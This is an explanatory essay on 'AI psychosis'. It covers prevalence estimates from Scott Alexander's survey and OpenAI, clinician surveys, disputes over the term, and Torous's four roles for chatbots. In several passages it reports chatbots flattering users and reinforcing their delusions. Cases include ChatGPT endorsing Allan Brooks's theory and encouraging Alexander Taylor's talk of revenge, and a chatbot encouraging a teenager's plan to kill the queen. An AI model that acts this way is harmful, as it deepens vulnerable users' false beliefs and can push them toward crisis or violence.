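In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate directly how common the chatbot cases were. He surveyed his readers without telling them the topic beforehand, and 4,156 responded. His main question was whether they, or anyone among their family, co-workers and 100 closest friends, had shown signs of AI psychosis. About 1.7% said yes.

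Alexander assumed that each respondent had 150 such people in their life, or 623,400 people in total. Respondents reported 77 cases among them, or about 1 in 8,000. Since chatbots had only been popular for a year or so, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

To check this indirect method, Alexander also asked respondents how many people close to them were called Michael or had an identical twin. The answers implied rates of 1.2% and 0.3%, against known rates of 1.3% and 0.4%. This supports the arithmetic, but it is much easier to know that a friend is called Michael than that he is psychotic, let alone that a chatbot was involved. Alexander has a relative with an unorthodox theory of evolution who took it up again with the help of chatbots after years of apparent inactivity. Alexander wrote that if he had known the man less well, he would have thought the chatbot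 had caused the theory.

Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough to classify and seemed to fit the topic:

- In 19, the person already had a diagnosis such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.
- In another 19, the person had a major risk factor, such as using drugs that can induce psychosis.
- In 16, the person had picked up strange ideas but remained mostly normal.
- In 6, the person had no known risk factor and now seemed fully psychotic.

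Alexander based his strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year on the last group, a tenth of the total. Six is so small a count that chance alone could plausibly have made it 2 or 13. A friend who doesn't mention a psychiatric history may also not know about it, which would make the estimate too high, while cases that nobody noticed would make it too low. The figures are good enough as an order of magnitude, which is all Alexander offered them as, at a time when he knew of no other attempt to measure the problem.

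In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania in a given week. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, according to The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*. (Becker's Behavioral Health gives the 0.07% as a monthly figure, but the Journal and Galaxy Brain give it as weekly.) OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users discussed suicide in a given week, which comes to 1.2 million people.

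| Estimate | What it counts | Rate | Among 800 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | New psychotic disorders from any cause | 26.6 per 100,000 a year | 213,000 a year |
| Astral Codex Ten, loose | Acquaintances reported as showing signs of AI psychosis | 10 per 100,000 a year | 80,000 a year |
| Astral Codex Ten, strict | The same, but fully psychotic and with no known risk factor | 1 per 100,000 a year | 8,000 a year |
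| OpenAI | Users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania | 70 per 100,000 a week | 560,000 a week |

Comparing OpenAI's 560,000 with the 213,000 can't show whether ChatGPT raises the risk of psychosis, because the two figures measure different things. The base rate counts people who newly develop a disorder in a year, while OpenAI counted everyone showing signs in a week, including people who have been ill for decades. Its count may include the same person in many weeks. By common estimates, about 1 in 250 people has a psychotic disorder at any given time, which would be 3.2 million of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's figure is well below that, but ChatGPT could still raise the risk, since many people with a disorder will have no symptoms in a particular week or won't mention them to a chatbot.

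Detection errors matter a lot at rates this low. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000, 400,000 of the 560,000 would be errors. The method could also have missed many people whose delusions looked like ordinary enthusiasm.

None of these figures measures harm caused by chatbots. The base rate does not account for chatbot use, OpenAI's estimate does not identify causes, and Alexander's estimate relies on friends' opinions. The base rate also leaves out some of the people Hill wrote about. If Allan Brooks was never psychotic, as his therapist thought, a count of psychotic disorders would not include his episode.

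If chatbots caused every one of Alexander's strict cases, and none of those people would otherwise have become psychotic, new cases of psychosis would rise by only about 4%. A psychiatric service covering half a million people would see around 138 new cases in a year instead of 133, an increase no clinician could distinguish from normal yearly variation. Among 800 million people, the same increase would be 8,000 additional cases a year. Romero could therefore be right that these cases are rare exceptions even if Hill is right that they are a serious problem.

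However, Romero's guess about the comments section now looks wrong. Unless most of OpenAI's 560,000 are false alarms, worrying conversations with ChatGPT vastly outnumber the comments on a newspaper article. Charlie Warzel, the host of Galaxy Brain, took OpenAI's estimates as a sign that the press might even be covering the problem too little. That goes too far, because the estimates provide little evidence about cause.

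### Hill's answer

Hill has said she doesn't know how common such cases are. In September 2025 she told The Verge that chatbots were clearly harming some people and that "the question is how many". Companies tend to call these cases rare, but she wasn't sure they were, and thought the companies' own data would probably provide part of the answer. She suggested looking for people who used a chatbot for eight hours a day for three weeks and then disappeared. On The Jordan Harbinger Show she said she felt as if she were doing quality control for OpenAI.

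This is a fair reply to the demand for a denominator. Unlike reporters, OpenAI can search hundreds of millions of private conversations. The figures it published in October, the month after the Verge interview, show that it could produce at least a rough estimate. Hill noted on Galaxy Brain that the analysis dated from August to October, and wondered how much higher the rates had been earlier in the year. Most of her cases were from the spring, before GPT-5 came out, so the October estimates may understate the rates at that time.

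Hill's argument is weaker for ordinary users than for severe cases. She told The Verge that she was almost more scared of the effects on ordinary users, such as people who write to her about a minor billing dispute because ChatGPT has convinced them it is a huge story. Romero agrees that flattery is extremely common, but he distinguishes it sharply from driving someone to a breakdown, while Hill treats the two as related. She may be right, but the messages a reporter receives are poor evidence of how hundreds of millions of people are changing.

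### Asking clinicians

In January 2026, Valentino-DeVries and Hill published a survey in which more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the Times about patients' experiences with chatbots. More than 30 of them described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts. Many also mentioned benefits, such as helping patients understand their diagnoses, letting them practise skills, or serving as a nonjudgmental sounding board.

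This fixes one defect of the earlier reporting, because ChatGPT did not choose the clinicians. It also gives some of the context that Romero asked for, but it is no better as a measure of frequency. Clinicians with a dramatic case had more reason to respond than clinicians without one, so the result does not mean that 30% of clinicians have seen such an emergency. The total number of patients they treat is also missing. And people who come to no harm from a chatbot have no reason to mention it to a psychiatrist.

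One respondent, a forensic psychiatrist at the University of California, Davis, did give a total against which to compare the number of cases. Becker's reports that in one year the psychiatrist evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies, and that in two of them a chatbot had intensified delusional thinking before the crime. Both had developed messianic beliefs. Everyone in this group was being evaluated because their mental state was in question after a violent crime, so the proportion is of almost no use for estimating how common such cases are among users in general.

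Some researchers are alarmed anyway. Columbia Magazine reports that there is reason to suspect a "looming public health threat", while acknowledging that nobody yet knows exactly how chatbots are affecting people. It cites the dozens of cases in the news as one reason for concern. To that extent, the experts' alarm is based on the same press reports that critics call a panic, so it can't independently confirm them.

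## Is "AI psychosis" a diagnosis, and did Hill treat it as one?

"AI psychosis", the usual name for these cases, is not a diagnosis. Psychiatrists diagnose particular disorders that involve psychosis, such as schizophrenia, delusional disorder or bipolar disorder with psychotic features, and no such disorder is specific to chatbot users. The term therefore doesn't help much in defining a case, and nobody can count cases properly without an agreed definition. Hill says she doesn't use the term, though podcasts have used it to promote her reporting.

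### Where the name came from

In 2023, before the term "AI psychosis" appeared, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, summarise his reasoning that the conversations seem realistic and that few users understand the technology, which leaves room for paranoia. MDLinx's *AI-induced psychosis* quotes the editorial's advice that clinicians be aware of the possibility and get to know the chatbots their patients might be reacting to.

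On Galaxy Brain, Hill cited this editorial as a sign that the danger was already known. She remembered it as being about how chatbots "were going to cause delusions" in susceptible people, a firmer prediction than Østergaard's hypothesis.

The term "AI psychosis" spread in 2025 through online forums and the press, at first often as "ChatGPT psychosis". By early August it had appeared in the headline of a TIME article, Hart (2025), *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis*. Later that month The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) ran a Washington Post explainer in which Ashleigh Golden of Stanford's medical school said the term was "not in any clinical diagnostic manual" but had arisen in response to a real and "pretty concerning" pattern of chatbots reinforcing delusions.

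Doctors have since adopted the term. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) used it in JAMA Psychiatry, a leading journal. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026) kept it in quotation marks. But using the term in a journal doesn't imply that it is a diagnosis. Hudon and Stip (2025) wrote in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* that they meant it "strictly as a descriptive and heuristic label".

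### What clinicians object to

Some clinicians think "psychosis" is the wrong word because many of the reported cases involve delusions without hallucinations or disorganised thought. This objection is fairly weak. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, the psychiatrist Ragy Girgis explains that any one of four symptoms, including delusions, is enough for psychosis.

It is harder to tell whether everyone in these stories had a delusion, because a delusion has to withstand clear evidence against it. Allan Brooks gave up his theory soon after Gemini rejected it, whereas Ms. A, the patient in the San Francisco case report, needed antipsychotic medication. Augustin and colleagues note that researchers have not established whether previously healthy users develop disordered thinking like that seen in schizophrenia. They suggest that these users may have more in common with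 people swayed by confirmation bias or social influence.

Other cases look more like mania. Maggie Harrison Dupré, who has covered many of them for Futurism, said on the podcast Depresh Mode (2025) that the crises involved delusion and mania, and only "in some cases" full-blown psychosis. Vasan, the psychiatrist who read Brooks's chats, also thought she saw a manic episode with psychotic features.

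In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander offers a guess at how these conditions might run together. Most people who miss a night's sleep are more tired the next day, but some people with bipolar disorder become less tired, sleep even less, and end up manic. He suggests that delusions could reinforce themselves in a similar way. A chatbot persuades somebody of something slightly stranger than what they already believed, and the idea is so exciting that they can't sleep. Lack of sleep scrambles their thinking and makes them more delusional, which in a predisposed person ends in a full psychotic episode. This fits Ms. A, although her sleep loss started with a long shift at work.

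"AI psychosis" also suggests that AI caused the psychosis, and "AI-induced psychosis", the term Preda used in a special report for the American Psychiatric Association's news service, makes that claim explicit. Several researchers at King's College London, including Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) in *Delusions by design?*, prefer "AI-associated delusions". That sounds more neutral, but Augustin and colleagues define it as false beliefs that a person and a chatbot actively construct together, which still makes the chatbot part of the cause. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* describes the cases as "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology", while accepting that chatbots make it easier for people to find support for their delusions.

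John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, thinks the label makes it harder to find out what is happening. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*, he says people apply it whenever AI is involved at all, which obscures the stories of those whom AI may really have made psychotic. It could also mislead families. Torous gives the example of a person developing schizophrenia who comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the schizophrenia, and relatives who blamed it might delay treatment.

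### Does a belief shared only with a chatbot count as a delusion?

A delusion is by definition a belief that the person's culture doesn't share, so someone who thinks demons are attacking them is delusional unless many people in their community think the same way. Alexander applies this rule to QAnon, a conspiracy theory spread on social media about child abuse by liberal elites. It has so many believers that psychiatrists don't treat belief in it as psychosis. But if chatbots convince a thousand people of a thousand different absurdities, each person holds a belief that nobody else shares and may count as delusional. Alexander asks whether this is "a meaningful difference, or an accounting convention".

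Alexander suspects that most people judge an idea largely by whether those around them accept it, so that a healthy person can pick up a bizarre belief from a group. For someone who talks mainly to a chatbot, the chatbot could take the group's place. He compares this with folie à deux, a rare condition in which a psychotic person passes a delusion on to an isolated companion, who usually recovers once the two are separated. With a chatbot, he thinks, the user normally suggests the idea, the chatbot returns it slightly stronger, and the exchange repeats until the user is certain. Augustin and colleagues cite a simulation by Dohnány and colleagues in which a chatbot's flattery and a user's paranoia reinforced each other in much this way.

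Like the companion, Brooks gave up his belief soon after another source contradicted it. But he wasn't isolated. Hill said on The Jordan Harbinger Show that he has many friends and talks to them every day. Those friends believed in the theory too, largely because ChatGPT had endorsed it.

An interviewee in the science magazine Nautilus gives a good reason not to treat a chatbot as a community. Even people who reinforce our distorted beliefs have their own connection to the world, whereas in a chatbot conversation the user is always at the centre. Alexander jokingly asks about a belief held by one person and 999 copies of ChatGPT. The copies add very little, because they share the same training and respond to what that person tells them. So a chatbot's agreement shouldn't stop a belief from counting as a delusion. But the believer isn't necessarily psychotic, since someone who would drop the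 belief on hearing good evidence is simply mistaken.

### What Hill calls it

When Charlie Warzel asked Hill on Galaxy Brain how she defined AI psychosis, she replied, "I don't use the term AI psychosis." She said she had used "delusional spirals", and that the "bigger umbrella" was addiction. The headlines of her main articles on delusions are consistent with this, referring to people "spiraling", a "delusional spiral" and users who "lost touch with reality".

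Other people attached the label to her work. The Verge put "AI psychosis" in the title of its interview with her, and Harbinger's show notes credit her with explaining how chatbots can trigger it. The Atlantic's description of the Galaxy Brain episode is more careful and says she spent a year on what is "informally called" AI psychosis. Someone who knew her reporting only from podcast listings could easily think the term was hers.

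Hill has sometimes used clinical language, though. She told The Verge that people in delusional spirals have "essentially psychotic breakdowns, manic episodes", and her examples included people who came to think they were mathematical geniuses. On Harbinger's show she spoke of "almost like manic episodes", but also said that Brooks's therapist had told her he did not have a mental illness. It is hard to see how both descriptions could apply to Brooks. "Essentially" and "almost" soften the claim, but most listeners will still take it as a diagnosis.

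"Delusional" is a clinical word, so some of the objections to "AI psychosis" also apply to Hill's own term, "delusional spiral". If Brooks's therapist is right that he was not clinically delusional, then strictly speaking he was not in a delusional spiral either. Her term is still better because it describes what happens in the conversation without naming an illness or saying who started it. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, took a version of the phrase from media reports for their interviews with users. Their version includes "AI-induced", a causal claim that Hill's wording leaves out.

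Hill's case for addiction rests on how long people like Brooks and Adam Raine used ChatGPT, which by her account was six, seven or eight hours a day for weeks. Addiction does cover Raine, whom "psychosis" doesn't fit at all. However, chatbot addiction isn't a recognised diagnosis either, and long hours don't prove it. A manic person may do almost anything for 14 hours a day, so heavy use can be a symptom of mania instead. Ms. A became psychotic within about two nights, which is too fast for addiction to explain much.

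Hill also described the problem to Warzel as over-reliance, or trusting the chatbot too much. This description is less dramatic than "AI psychosis" and probably more accurate. It covers people who are not ill, such as Amanda in Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse*. She spent four months asking ChatGPT about a man who had told her he couldn't be serious, and took its answers as proof that he was falling in love with her.

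### Torous's four roles

In *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis* (2026), a Lancet Digital Health paper that the Division of Digital Psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center summarises on its website, Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and Torous propose replacing the single label with four roles that a chatbot can play. Flathers is a computer scientist and Roux has lived experience of schizophrenia. Their abstract mentions the cases of Alexander Taylor and Brooks, without naming them, as examples of what the single label lumps together. It doesn't assign either man a role, but the definitions can be applied to what is publicly known about them:

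| Role of the chatbot | Definition | Taylor | Brooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | No | Unclear |
| Amplifier | Worsens existing psychiatric symptoms | Very likely | No known earlier symptoms |
| Co-author | Helps to develop a harmful story | Yes | Yes |
| Object | Becomes the focus of the delusion | Yes | Mostly no |

Taylor's earlier diagnoses rule out the catalyst role. Given the timing of his crisis, ChatGPT was very likely an amplifier, but confirming this would require knowing how he was sleeping that spring and whether his treatment had changed. The other two roles are clearer. The chatbot was the object of his delusion, because he believed that Juliet was a conscious being whom OpenAI had killed, and it was a co-author, because it encouraged his talk of revenge. Torous's own example of a co-author is the chatbot that encouraged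 a British teenager in his plan to kill the queen, before he broke into Windsor Castle in 2021.

ChatGPT was clearly a co-author for Brooks as well, because it named his theory and told him whom to warn. He trusted it far too much, but his belief was about mathematics, not ChatGPT. It is unclear whether ChatGPT was a catalyst, because the public record doesn't establish whether Brooks was ever psychotic or, if he was, whether cannabis and lost sleep would explain it.

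A transcript can show that a chatbot was the co-author or object of a delusion, but determining whether it was a catalyst or an amplifier requires a medical history. This is why Torous warns against concluding much from press reports, which may omit details such as a family history of schizophrenia.

Torous considers the catalyst role "very rare" and thinks the other three are more common. He expected a wave of patients when he read about AI psychosis, but it never came. He relies on the general experience of his field, where people are not turning up at hospital saying that AI caused their illness. This is some evidence, but people in the middle of a delusion rarely think that they are ill, let alone that a chatbot is to blame, so clinicians who don't ask could miss cases.

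Bergson and colleagues searched Vanderbilt University Medical Center's electronic health records for cases. Dolan (2026) reports in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* that 61% of the cases they found were in patients having their first episode of psychosis. This doesn't necessarily contradict Torous, because a first episode isn't proof of a catalyst. The person in his schizophrenia example would also be a first-episode patient, and would probably have become ill anyway.

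His definition of a catalyst shifts a little during the interview. He first describes it as triggering symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness, which would include Ms. A. He later describes a person who was "not likely to develop the illness", which may exclude her because of her sleep loss and stimulant medication. The second, stricter definition is the relevant one for deciding whether chatbots can make healthy people psychotic, but it is much harder to prove that a case meets it.

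### The case for keeping an informal name

Official recognition of a new disorder can take a long time. The fourth edition of the DSM, the American diagnostic manual, came out in 1994 and the fifth in 2013. In an American Psychological Association survey described in epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026), more than three-quarters of psychologists already had patients who had discussed using AI for mental health. The article advises clinicians to ask about chatbot use and watch for dependency or distorted thinking that a chatbot has reinforced. Preda's report also gives clinicians a first response, which includes checking the patient's safety and pausing harmful use.

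None of this strictly requires a name. Østergaard gave similar advice in 2023, before "AI psychosis" was in common use, and a doctor can ask how late somebody stays up talking to ChatGPT without using any such term. A name is more useful to relatives looking for help and to researchers looking for each other's work. Kumari and Otermans, psychologists at Brunel University of London, use "chatbot psychosis" when they call for systematic research into both the users and the technology.

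"AI-associated psychosis" would serve these purposes nearly as well as "AI psychosis" and would mislead fewer people about the cause. But the shorter name is already in headlines and medical journals, and is unlikely to go away. Whichever name clinicians use, they can follow Torous's suggestion to ask whether the AI was the catalyst instead of whether a case is AI psychosis.
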